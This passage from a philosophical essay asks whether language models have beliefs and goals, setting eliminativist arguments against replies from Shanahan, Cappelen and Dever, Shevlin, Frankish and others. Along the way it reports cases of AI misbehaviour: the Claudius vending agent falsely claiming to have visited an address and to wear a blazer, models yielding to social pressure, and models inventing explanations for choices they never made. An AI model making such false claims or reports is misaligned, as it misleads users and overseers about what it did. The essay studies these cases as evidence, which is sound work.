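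An eliminativist could use these points to make the same form of argument about goals as about beliefs: a goal would have to be a separate component, trained networks contain no such component, and so they have no goals. Belrose and Pope had a narrower purpose. In the discussion of the post, Belrose called this part "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers not persuaded by their main objection to the fear of scheming.

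Their view also doesn't support the first step of the eliminativist's argument. If having a goal is a matter of how a system behaves, it doesn't require a separate component. And reducing something to something else is different from showing that it doesn't exist. As Ramsey and colleagues note, physicists reduced temperature to the average energy of moving molecules, and temperature still exists.

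The main reply in the discussion was that attributing a goal to a system does more than summarise its behaviour. Suppose we have watched a chess program for a long time without seeing it turn a pawn into a knight, which is rarely a good move. A list of what the program has done gives us no reason to expect the move. But if we say the program is trying to win, we will predict the move as soon as it becomes the best one available. When such predictions keep succeeding, the program's many tendencies must be organised around winning somehow, and saying that it learned a lot of tendencies doesn't explain why they fit together so well.

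Belrose and Pope could accept most of this, since they allow that a goal may compactly explain a system's behaviour. The remaining dispute is whether anything inside the system corresponds to that explanation. For language models, the answer may depend on whether "the system" means the trained weights or an instance of the model. The weights probably have no slot for a single ruling goal, but an instance has something very like one in its context window. If an engineer replaces "fix the date bug" with "fix the currency bug", the model will start working on the currency code with no change to its weights. This matches how people described the goal slot, except that the contents are ordinary text that anyone can read.

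Researchers have found something similar in the activations. When a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, a model can usually continue the pattern. Friedman and Duede describe how researchers identified the parts of the network that mattered most for this, averaged their outputs over many examples and added the averages together. The sum, called a function vector, makes the model carry out the task when it is present in the activations. Williams, whose work they discuss, argues that function vectors have some but not all of the features of intentions. They can represent a task in general terms that many different outputs would satisfy.

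A function vector for "give the opposite" meets the three requirements that Ramsey and colleagues set for beliefs, because researchers can isolate it, say what it is for and show that it affects the output. It is still very different from a lasting ambition. To test whether the coding agent has a similar state for its repair, a researcher could try to transfer the relevant activations to a session whose prompt mentions no bug. If the agent in that session searched for the date check, and opened another file when the check wasn't in the first, the activations would be carrying the goal.

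### Which accounts of belief are at risk

The argument doesn't apply to accounts on which belief depends only on behaviour or dispositions. For Schwitzgebel, for example, it wouldn't matter if a language model stored its information about Paris in a thousand overlapping pieces. It wouldn't matter to interpretationists either, provided that attributing beliefs to the model predicted its behaviour well. Ramsey and colleagues assume that folk psychology is a theory about inner causes, and don't refute these views.

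Egan accepts that assumption and still thinks folk psychology is safe. On her account, when people talk about beliefs in everyday life, they imply that inner states cause behaviour, but they imply nothing about how a brain or computer realises those states. It would then take a much more surprising discovery to show that a language model had no beliefs, for instance that its answers about Paris did not depend on any information it had stored about Paris.

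The argument does threaten representationalists who, like Fodor, require each belief to be a distinct inner symbol. If researchers established that they couldn't change a model's information about Paris without scrambling everything else it had stored, these representationalists would have to deny that the model believed Paris was the capital of France, however well it answered questions. The evidence so far suggests that a model's information can be changed separately, but it mostly concerns activations, and this is harder to show for facts stored in a large model's weights.

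Other representationalists are more flexible. Ramsey and colleagues quote William Lycan, who expected science to show that belief is an inner, information-bearing state with perhaps only a few of the properties that common sense gives it. They object that somebody this tolerant might as well say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. The objection is a fair warning, but the two cases differ. Chemists said that phlogiston left a burning object, whereas oxygen combines with it, so calling oxygen "phlogiston" would contradict the theory's main claim. If a state in a language model carries the information that Paris is the capital of France, guides the model's answers and can be changed with little effect on the rest, then it does most of what people expect of a belief. It differs from the traditional picture mainly because it is spread across many numbers that also have other functions,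 and few people who talk about beliefs have any opinion about that.

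## The argument that prediction or role play explains the output

Someone who accepts that a network contains states that carry information can still doubt that it has beliefs, on the grounds that something else already explains what it writes. Perhaps it only predicts the next token, or repeats what training put into it, or plays a part. These suggestions differ a great deal, but they all support an argument of the same form:

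1. Some cause explains a model's outputs.
2. That cause involves no belief or goal.
3. We should not posit beliefs or goals that we don't need to explain the outputs.
4. So models have no beliefs or goals.

Step 3 is the principle of parsimony, which is strictly only a rule about what not to assert. Still, if some cause explained everything a model did and left no causal role for beliefs, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model probably had no beliefs.

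Step 2 is the weak point, because an explanation that doesn't use the word "belief" can still describe one. An engineer could list every instruction that the booking program executes when it rejects 29 February. The list would explain the rejection completely without using the word "bug", even though a few of its lines would be the bug. So for each proposed cause, we need to know whether it replaces a belief or only describes one in other words.

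### Predicting the next token

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" wants to know who walked on the Moon, but is really asking the bare model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The same is true when the prompt is "Twinkle twinkle", or when it is about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. People know that the first prompt concerns the world, the second a nursery rhyme and the third a novel, but Shanahan argues that these distinctions do not appear in what the model does.

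He therefore thinks it is a mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone who knows that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" does not thereby know any fact about twinkling.

Shanahan considers the reply that a network might develop mechanisms that deserve the name "belief" because they help it predict. He answers that such mechanisms could not be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, since the bare model has nothing outside the text to compare it with. For much the same reason, he thinks a simple chatbot has no beliefs. He leaves open the possibility that a system built on a language model could have them, but says it would need to be more than a simple conversational agent.

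Shanahan's case therefore rests on the condition that a believer must be able to check what it says against the world. This matters for the coding agent, which predicts tokens like any other language model but also runs programs and reads the results. Suppose it writes that the faulty date check is in one file, searches for it, finds it in another and edits that one instead. It has corrected itself using the search result, which is something other than the statistics of text. This may fall short of everything he means by checking, but the objection that the system has no access to anything outside its text no longer applies.

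A mechanism for prediction can probably also be sensitive to truth. "Predicting the next token" describes a task but doesn't specify how a system does it. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to pair up two ten-digit numbers, so no collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of their sums. A model that reliably completed new sums would have to be adding, and its output would depend on the true answer even though it had never counted anything. A given model may fail to learn addition, but the task of prediction doesn't prevent it from learning.

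### What "just" leaves out

Cruder, popular versions of the argument call language models "just autocomplete on steroids" and treat that as settling whether they have beliefs and goals. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan being a basketball player doesn't mean he is just a basketball player, and a Van Gogh is a great painting as well as pigment suspended in oil.

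They also consider a version with the added premise that predicting text fully explains everything a model does. If "everything" includes understanding questions and changing one's mind, they reply, the sceptic has granted the capacities in dispute. If it excludes them, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But the sceptic can avoid this dilemma by describing what needs explaining neutrally, as the fact that certain tokens appeared on the screen. We can ask why the model printed "Paris" without first deciding whether it understood the question. The sceptic still has to show, however, that an explanation of the tokens rules out a belief.

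In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) explains why describing a model as a predictor is usually compatible with attributing beliefs and goals to it. He draws on the cognitive scientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that we can describe almost any information-processing system at three levels. A pocket calculator adds numbers, does so by carrying digits from one column to the next, and carries digits by switching transistors. All three descriptions are true, and the third doesn't show that the calculator isn't adding. Likewise, describing a model as multiplying matrices or predicting tokens doesn't exclude a psychological description at a higher level.

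Shevlin allows for exceptions. Some people report that they have no mental imagery, yet do well at tasks that others solve by rotating a mental image. We say that these people manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, because the concept of imagery is partly about how the mind does the task. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and expects that nausea and pain are also deep. Shallow concepts depend mainly on what a system does at a high level. He thinks belief and desire are plausibly shallow, though a representationalist such as Fodor would disagree. If belief is at all deep, some discoveries about how a model works could rule out its having beliefs.

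### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose workings seem to rule out intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine converses as well as the people who wrote the list, but Block thought the machine itself clearly had no intelligence.

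The lookup explanation is no more "low-level" than the explanation by next-token prediction. It competes with an explanation by belief because it implies that the machine's answers are unconnected. Suppose the machine tells one user that the embassy is in Paris because Paris is the capital of France, and tells another to visit Paris to see the French parliament. These answers come from two separate entries, and changing the first to say Lyon would leave the second as it was. The programmers' belief that Paris is the capital connects the two answers, but nothing in the machine contributes to both, so nothing in it could be a belief that explains both.

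A language model cannot produce all its responses by looking them up in a stored list. If a user had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn of a 20-turn conversation, the list would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. Llama 3.3 70B has about 7 × 10¹⁰ weights. A network of that size can respond sensibly to so many conversations only if the same weights help produce the responses in a great many of them.

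This doesn't prove that any of the shared machinery is about Paris. It might consist of loosely related rules of thumb, and some outputs, such as "little star" and the stock answer to the surgeon riddle, probably do come from something like a lookup table. Researchers therefore have to test each topic separately. They can alter whatever produces one answer and see whether related answers change too, as happened when researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board state.

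How much Block's machine helps the eliminativist also depends on the account of belief. During its hour, the machine would pass every consistency test that its programmers could pass. Block aimed the example at people who think that behaving sensibly is enough for intelligence, and a representationalist can agree with him that it is not. An interpretationist, or a dispositionalist who ignores internal structure, has to credit the machine with beliefs or find another reason to deny that it has them, such as that its dispositions last only an hour or that nobody could ever build it. If they accept that the machine has beliefs, then discovering that a language model worked by lookup would not be enough to show them that the model lacks beliefs.

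### Explanations from training

Other arguments start from how a model acquired its abilities. Grzankowski and colleagues group these with arguments from a model's mechanism as the "etiological strategy". Some of these arguments are meant to show that a mental state is unnecessary because the causal history already explains the behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues say such an argument works only if accepting the historical explanation means rejecting the mental one, and the historical explanation is the better of the two.

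The history of an answer often explains it without ruling out that the speaker believes it. Suppose Tom says that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. If we learn that a teacher taught him the date, we have learnt how he came to believe it. But if we learn that somebody is paying him to answer "1066" to every question, his answer no longer gives us a reason to think he believes it, because the payment explains the answer without the belief.

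When language models describe their own feelings, training seems to produce the descriptions without the feelings playing a part. Human text is full of such descriptions, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this plausibly explains why models produce them, whether or not the models feel anything. Shevlin gives the example of Claudius, an instance of Claude that Anthropic set up to run a vending business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It could do neither, and the best explanation is that people in its training data often say such things.

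Training on text explains why a language model recommends Paris to someone looking for an embassy in France, but it does so by explaining how the model's weights came to carry information about Paris. In this case, saying that the model got its answer from its training data is like saying that a person learned something from a teacher.

The second condition is also hard to meet. Parsimony decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and "it was trained to predict the next token" is very uninformative because it fits "Paris", "Lyon" and a reply in rhyming couplets equally well. By contrast, if the ability to reason about what people believe explains how a model works out where a character will look for a secretly moved toy, the model should also succeed at quite different problems that require such reasoning.

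A sceptic might propose that the model only matches superficial patterns, which predicts that the model will fail when the story is changed slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues note that this prediction comes from the pattern-matching hypothesis, not from the model's training history. That history is compatible with the model's behaviour whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the prediction has to be tested.

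Other etiological arguments are meant to show that a model's history rules out a mental state. Emily Bender and co-authors argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot express communicative intent, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could learn to represent what people want while learning to predict them, and that this is especially likely during fine-tuning, which rewards responses that people prefer. They add that these arguments rely on claims about what a mental state requires, which are seldom settled.

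### Drives that evolution gave animals

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traces differences in goals between animals and AI systems to how each is selected. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so an animal's abilities all developed to serve survival and reproduction. Developers select the parameters, designs and training methods that do best at useful tasks, and nothing in this process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler concludes that AI systems by default show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when somebody gives them one, and have no built-in drive to preserve themselves or gather resources.

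Drexler's title is stronger than his argument. He accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways, because they have learnt such patterns from human text or through reinforcement learning. He denies only that these goals are foundational, in the sense of organising the whole system as survival organises an animal. He thinks that learnt goals depend on context and that developers can change them. A coding agent could therefore have the goal of fixing the date bug even if Drexler is right.

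In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites Drexler and suggests that we use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have fixed drives bound up with a sense of self, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context, and they do nothing unless someone asks them to. A person who reserves the word for the first kind can truthfully say that models have no goals, but this strict use would also exclude ordinary human goals, such as finishing a crossword before lunch.

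Drexler's own comparison with domestic animals shows why the origin of a goal matters less than it may seem. Breeders selected sheepdogs for their usefulness on farms, but a dog gathering stray sheep is clearly pursuing a goal. The origin may be more informative about a goal's range. Drexler remarks that a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play often, or at all. A chess program could aim every move at winning and still do nothing to start a game.

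### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack the intentions that meaningful speech needs. In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, but most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore helps determine what her words meant, even against the obvious interpretation.

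They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" means one thing in Canada and can mean another in Britain. The intentions need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and for one of them to lead her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model cannot have even these undemanding intentions:

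- The software that divides text into tokens looks for frequent strings of characters, not for units of meaning.
- The token for "bat" becomes the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can process images or proteins, so nothing in it registers that it is dealing with language.
- Training only ever teaches a model to predict tokens.

The second reason holds only for the first step. Self-attention then mixes in information from earlier words, so the activations for "bat" after a sentence about caves will differ from those after a sentence about cricket. Human listeners also start with the same sound for both meanings. The argument depends on whether the later activations separate the two meanings and lead to suitable outputs, which researchers can examine with probes and edits. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that worked across languages suggest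 that models do go beyond strings of characters, but they don't show that those features refer to anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so they argue that the model's outputs depend on statistics and not on meaning. But it is hard to change what words mean without changing the statistics of the texts. If the community's word "hot" meant cold, its members would write that Antarctica is hot, and the model would learn something different. To keep the texts the same, one has to reinterpret all the words together so that people still believe the same sentences, and the resulting language would be very contrived.

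The argument is about meaning, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that models lack beliefs. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without meaning anything by a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that *if* models have implicit beliefs, these are about statistical relations between tokens, but an eliminativist couldn't accept that models have even those beliefs.

They explain why the outputs nevertheless seem meaningful by comparing them to a trail an ant leaves in the sand that happens to look like a sentence. A reader who sees words in the trail is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. They call the meaning the reader attributes "ersatz meaning". Other writers have applied the idea of pretence to the chatbot itself.

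### Playing a character

Shevlin compares three views. On the "mindless machines" view, attributions of mental states to language models are false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, they are still false, but useful in the way that talk about fictional characters is. On the third view, models are minimal cognitive agents, and some attributions are true.

The eliminativist adapts the role-play view from a 2023 paper by Shanahan and co-authors, who recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a role so that people could use words like "believes" without misleading themselves. They avoided strong claims about what underlies the role. The eliminativist goes further, claiming that the helpful assistant is a character whose beliefs are as fictional as those of Sherlock Holmes, and that there is nothing else present that could have beliefs.

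The role-play view explains Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer well, along with companion chatbots' claims to feel a touch on the skin. It has more trouble explaining why the character is so predictable. An actor playing an angry man may not be angry, but he intends to seem angry and knows how angry men behave. We can predict what Holmes will do because Arthur Conan Doyle had a mind and kept Holmes consistent. If a chatbot is a character, it needs an actor or an author, and the eliminativist denies that there is one.

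One reply is that human writers supplied the patterns and the model combines them. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds words or part of a drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense even though nobody intended it. He thinks the comparison fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than it fits current assistants, which keep a stable persona while searching the web, interpreting pictures and working with other agents.

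Role play is least adequate as an explanation when the performance has real results. An actor can play a surgeon without knowing any surgery, but if a real patient's appendix is removed and the patient recovers, someone in the room knew how to operate. Similarly, a coding agent may be playing a cheerful programmer when it writes that it is happy to help, but role play alone does not explain how it repaired a booking program that had rejected 29 February. The people whose code it learnt from never saw this program, so their knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. The repair doesn't yet show that the agent has beliefs, since competence might consist in something less.

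Frankish also describes chatbots as playing a game, but he doesn't treat their beliefs as fictional. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a reader who wanted to see the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Following Dennett, he takes predictive success to be enough for attributing beliefs, so he concludes that models have a vast number of them.

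He attributes only one basic desire to language models, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. He argues that models have no wish to inform or comfort anyone, because doing so would serve no need of theirs. He calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". He also considers whether their basic desire might instead be to predict the next word. That interpretation is possible, but it requires attributing such detailed beliefs about word sequences to the model that it offers no advantage over treating the model as a designed artefact.

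The argument from needs is not very convincing, since Frankish grants that a chess computer has no needs and still credits it with a desire to play chess. His argument from parsimony is stronger, because a single desire predicts everything a chatbot writes. He attributes more desires to people because their words are part of a much wider pattern of behavior. A coding agent also shows some of this wider behavior when it opens files, runs tests and changes a program that customers use. By Frankish's standard, that is a reason to attribute to it at least one more goal, getting the program to accept the date.

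Shevlin leans towards the third view, on which belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with others in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with it. Models would score low on feeling, and what they pick up in conversation often disappears when the conversation ends. But people's beliefs also vary in both respects. A political conviction may last a lifetime and be painful to give up, while a belief about where one left one's glasses is forgotten by evening.

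### The missing bearer

Talk of characters and actors leads to a further argument. Suppose a chatbot writes a comic sketch in which a tour guide insists that Lyon is the capital of France. When the user asks, the chatbot says the capital is Paris. In another conversation, a different user has argued the same chatbot into doubting that Paris is the capital. The same weights produce all three responses. If the model, the conversation and the character "believe" different things, and nothing makes one of them the true believer, then perhaps none of them believes anything.

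Uncertainty about what has the beliefs and goals doesn't show that nothing has them. If a gallery can't decide whether Rembrandt or one of his pupils painted a portrait, somebody still painted it. There may also be several things with different beliefs and goals, just as a company can be committed to a plan that most of its staff expect to fail.

Philosophers have proposed different candidates for what has the beliefs and goals. Frankish sets aside the abstract model, on the grounds that abstract things don't cause anything, and assumes that the believer is a physical copy running on a server. He adds that there may be a case for choosing the shorter-lived activity that a single chat session creates. Chalmers ties the quasi-agent to the thread of a conversation, which can continue even if a different server handles each message. Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationist definition doesn't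 specify a candidate in advance, so more than one might qualify. One could also choose the character, which may appear in many conversations.

Each choice changes what counts as an inconsistency:

| Bearer | Two conversations give opposite answers | One conversation gives opposite answers | The tour guide says Lyon and the assistant says Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent, if the model only portrays the guide |
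| A physical copy | Inconsistent only if the same copy ran both | Inconsistent only if the same copy gave both answers | Consistent, if the copy only portrays the guide |
| The thread | Consistent, since there are two believers | Inconsistent, or a change of mind | Consistent, if the guide is a fiction within the thread |
| The character | Inconsistent if the same character speaks in both | Inconsistent if the same character gives both answers | Consistent, since there are two characters |

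An eliminativist who argues from contradictions must therefore first choose what would hold the beliefs, such as the trained model or a single instance of it, and keep to that choice. The choice can also affect how an experiment should be interpreted. Smolin and Wilder's models, for example, gave different estimates after different passages of reasoning about the same case. This variation is instability in one believer if the trained model holds the beliefs, but ordinary disagreement between several believers if each instance holds its own.

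The same applies to goals. Suppose a coding agent fills its context window and leaves a note for a fresh session that the date check still needs fixing. The new session reads the note but upgrades a library instead. If the goal belonged to the trained model, a single agent has dropped its goal. If each session has its own goals, the first session kept its goal to the end, and the second may never have adopted it.

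## Whether the same arguments would deny human beliefs

A woman may leave herself a note to fix a leaking tap, find it the next morning and clean the oven instead. Nobody concludes that she has no goals. People contradict themselves, answer a question differently when someone rewords it, abandon plans and hide their motives. The parity objection to eliminativism starts from these facts:

1. If an argument shows that language models have no beliefs or goals, it shows the same about anything else that fits its premises.
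2. People fit the premises.
3. People have beliefs and goals.
4. So the argument does not show that models have none.

This reasoning is valid, but step 2 needs checking for each argument. It clearly holds for the argument from relations, since Putnam and Burge were writing about people when they argued that surroundings help determine what a belief is about. It also holds, at least sometimes, for the argument from detection, because a person can die without revealing a secret. Psychologists have done experiments that bear on whether it holds for the argument from intermittent behaviour.

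Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes an argument against attributing beliefs to language models. Anyone who thinks models have beliefs still has to give evidence that they do.

### How people lose track of their own opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. The participants then turned back to the first page to explain some of their answers. By then a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, so that two of the statements now said the opposite of what the participants had rated. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should.

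Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and they often argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. Even when people had originally chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. An eliminativist could say of these participants, as she does of chatbots, that the words on the page explain both answers, rather than a lasting opinion. But there are signs that the opinions had lasted. In the same experiment, people who had agreed or disagreed more strongly with a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, which would be odd if their ratings reflected nothing. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in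 Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration, and that their voting intentions did not change. The original attitude seems to have kept affecting people while they argued against it.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose the better of two AI-written responses and then explain their choice. On 200 occasions, the page showed them the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Wu also calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of the models went along with this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%.

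The models had an advantage because their earlier answer and reasons were still in the context window, whereas the people had to remember theirs. When Wu kept only the letter of the chosen response and no reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false reports to accepting 51.7%, though six models still caught almost all of them. Models did much worse under social pressure. When they were told correctly what they had chosen but pressed to choose differently, they typically gave way in about 91% of trials. Neither people nor models appear reliably consistent in these results, so an eliminativist who cites such failures as evidence that models lack beliefs has to explain why they don't show the same about people.

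### A rule against excluding people

Cappelen and Dever turn this into a general rule they call the Anti-Discrimination Response. Anyone who proposes a condition that everything with a mind must meet should first check that ordinary people, in all their variety, meet it. If some people can think without having a certain feature, the fact that a model lacks it doesn't show that the model doesn't think.

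They apply the rule to what they call the Game of Lacks, in which a sceptic names something that models lack and claims that a mental capacity depends on it. For example, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that language models cannot assert anything. In their view, a speaker can make assertions only if it can be sanctioned for breaking the rules of assertion, and a model cannot be sanctioned because nothing is good or bad for it.

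Cappelen and Dever reply to such arguments in two ways. The first, "Not Needed", accepts that the model lacks the feature but denies that the capacity depends on it. The best support for this reply is a known case of somebody who has the capacity without the feature. The second, "Needed, But Present", accepts that the capacity depends on the feature but argues that the model has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. For instance, if thinking requires some perception of the world, a model may perceive the text people type, which reaches it as electrical signals, much as signals from the eye reach the brain.

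Those who attribute beliefs to models sometimes reverse the sceptic's argument. They argue that if belief requires a certain feature, and a model has beliefs, then the model must have that feature. This is legitimate when the evidence for the beliefs is stronger than the evidence that the feature is missing. But it is unlikely to persuade an eliminativist, who doesn't accept that the model has beliefs.

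The rule also has a gap, because it excludes only conditions that some people fail to meet. Every human being is alive, so an eliminativist can say that only living things have beliefs without breaking the rule. She still needs a reason to think that being alive matters to belief, and the rule does not help us judge whether she has one.

### Denying beliefs to people as well

Some eliminativists escape the parity objection by rejecting step 3. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) argues that nobody has beliefs or desires. He points out that people have used folk psychology for thousands of years without its predictions becoming more precise or reaching further into the future. He takes this as a sign that something is seriously wrong with the theory.

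Rosenberg also thinks that neuroscience now offers a rival to explaining behavior by beliefs. By recording which cells fire in a rat's brain, in what order and how strongly, researchers can tell where the rat is and predict which path it will take. In his view, these firings do for the rat exactly what beliefs about its surroundings would do, but they are not *about* anything. Since human brains have the same types of cell in a similar arrangement, he concludes that people have no beliefs either.

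A representationalist will probably say that the researchers have discovered how a rat's beliefs about places work, because the cells carry information about where the rat is and guide what it does next. Rosenberg argues that when neuroscientists call such patterns "representations", they have redefined the word so that it no longer implies content.

If he is right, saying that a language model has no beliefs would not distinguish it from the person using it. We would still want to know whether the model has whatever people have instead of beliefs, and Othello-GPT's editable record of the board looks rather like a rat's record of its position.

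The standard objection is that this kind of eliminativism refutes itself. Rosenberg discusses a version by the philosopher Paul Boghossian, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For a belief to have content is for it to have a truth condition, meaning a way the world has to be for the belief to be true.
2. The arguments against contentful beliefs work equally well against contentful sentences.
3. So if those arguments succeed, no sentence has a truth condition.
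4. "There are no beliefs" is a sentence, so it has no truth condition and cannot be true.

Rosenberg's reply depends on what truth is. On deflationary theories, calling "snow is white" true just says that snow is white, without attributing any further property to the sentence. An eliminativist can then call her own view true without implying that it has content. Boghossian objects that the eliminativist cannot consistently hold a deflationary theory, because she claims that some meaningful, declarative sentences have no truth conditions, while on a deflationary theory every such sentence automatically has them.

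Rosenberg answers that nobody has a satisfactory theory of the richer kind of truth that Boghossian needs. Philosophers have struggled for over a century with the liar paradox, which arises from sentences such as "This sentence is false". He thinks it would be overconfident to call eliminativism incoherent on the basis of any one theory of truth.

But Rosenberg also wants to say that neuroscience is better than folk psychology, not just more useful. He suggests calling predictively successful theories "eurt" and weak ones that never improve "eslaf" ("true" and "false" backwards), and leaving it to later research to find out what these properties are. This shows that the self-refutation objection doesn't quickly disprove eliminativism. But "eurt" names something nobody has described yet, so Rosenberg can't yet explain what makes neuroscience better. Cappelen and Dever say they are open to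 being convinced that people have no minds, but would like to hear why their being convinced wouldn't refute the view.

Someone who denies beliefs only to language models avoids this problem, because she can consistently believe that models have no beliefs. But she has to reject step 2 of the parity objection by naming a difference between models and people that matters to whether something has beliefs. If the difference only makes beliefs easier to detect in people, her argument becomes the argument from difficulty of detection.

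### A lasting body and needs

A person has one body for life, whereas a language model may run on many servers at once, and Chalmers links the entity users talk to with the conversation thread. This difference does make people easier to study, since a psychologist knows whose answers to compare.

It is less clear that belief itself requires a lasting body. Rosenberg mentions a patient known as HM, who could no longer form many kinds of new belief after surgeons destroyed part of his brain called the hippocampus. Suppose HM read that lunch was ready, walked to the dining room and forgot the message a few minutes later. While he was walking there, he surely believed that lunch was ready. The belief was real even though it was brief, and having a body that lasted for decades did not make it last longer. Similarly, a model's short memory limits which beliefs it can keep, but is no reason to deny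 that it has beliefs during a conversation.

Needs also help us detect beliefs. We can guess what a dog believes about an unattended sandwich because dogs need food. But believing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't seem to depend on needing anything.

Needs matter more to desire than to belief. Some people think that wanting something requires being able to benefit from getting it, or at least to enjoy it. On that view, a model without needs or feelings wants nothing. This would be a relevant difference between humans and the model, but it would not show that the model lacks beliefs, or that it lacks goals in the modest sense of outcomes its choices are directed at. The eliminativist would therefore have defended only part of her claim.

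### Degree of consistency

An eliminativist can admit that people are inconsistent and say that models are much more inconsistent. This difference matters on dispositionalist and interpretationist accounts, on which having a belief partly consists in behaving in a fairly regular way, so a system that was inconsistent enough would have no beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever consider whether a model's failures might be worse than ours because they are too frequent, too extreme or too strange.

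They argue that the standard for how often a believer can make such errors cannot be higher than an eight-year-old can meet, since eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up but plainly have beliefs. In a test they discuss, GPT-4 could answer 79% of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of questions that gave the mother's name and asked for her child. People may also find the second kind harder, because they think about Tom Cruise more often than about his mother. Even if GPT-4 did worse than a child would, a later model might not, so the argument might not apply to later models.

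Extreme failures are more worrying. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made an ordinary mistake, but if they say it is "grilled cheese sandwiches", we start to doubt that they understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that an explanation can remove the doubt, for example if the person misheard. They found that ChatGPT gave a needlessly complicated answer to an altered version of a familiar puzzle about a farmer crossing a river, but solved it when they told it to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before.

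Cappelen and Dever compare other failures, which are strange because the tasks are easy, to an illusion in human vision. People who look at the hollow side of a mask see a face that bulges outwards, because the visual system works on the assumption that most objects are convex. We don't conclude that they can't see. A model's training may likewise have suited it to conditions different from our normal ones.

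This suggestion is reasonable, but it needs limits, just as appeals to masks do. Cappelen and Dever accept that some systems fall short, such as ELIZA, an early chatbot whose simple tricks worked only in a narrow range of conversations.

Consistency is also imperfect evidence of belief. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer if it could see the answer and took it to be its own. The tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model. It then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A model that keeps an answer just because the answer is its own, as people often do, will look more consistent without having better reasons for what it says.

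So degree of consistency is a relevant difference, but it doesn't justify denying beliefs to all language models, because the strongest ones did too well in Smolin and Wilder's tests.

### First-person access

Many people feel they know through introspection that they have beliefs. Nobody can introspect on a model's behalf, and a model's reports about itself may only repeat what people say about themselves.

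People's reports about themselves are not very reliable either. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the position of the stockings, and they explained their choice by citing differences that did not exist.

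Models give similar explanations. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments in which models played games that involved making a secret choice. If nothing had fixed a choice, the model had none to retrieve later. When the choice was stated in the context window, two models recovered it in all 160 cases. The researchers also let random sampling determine a choice and added it to the text. The model then explained whichever choice had come up, so its explanation was no evidence of why it had made that choice.

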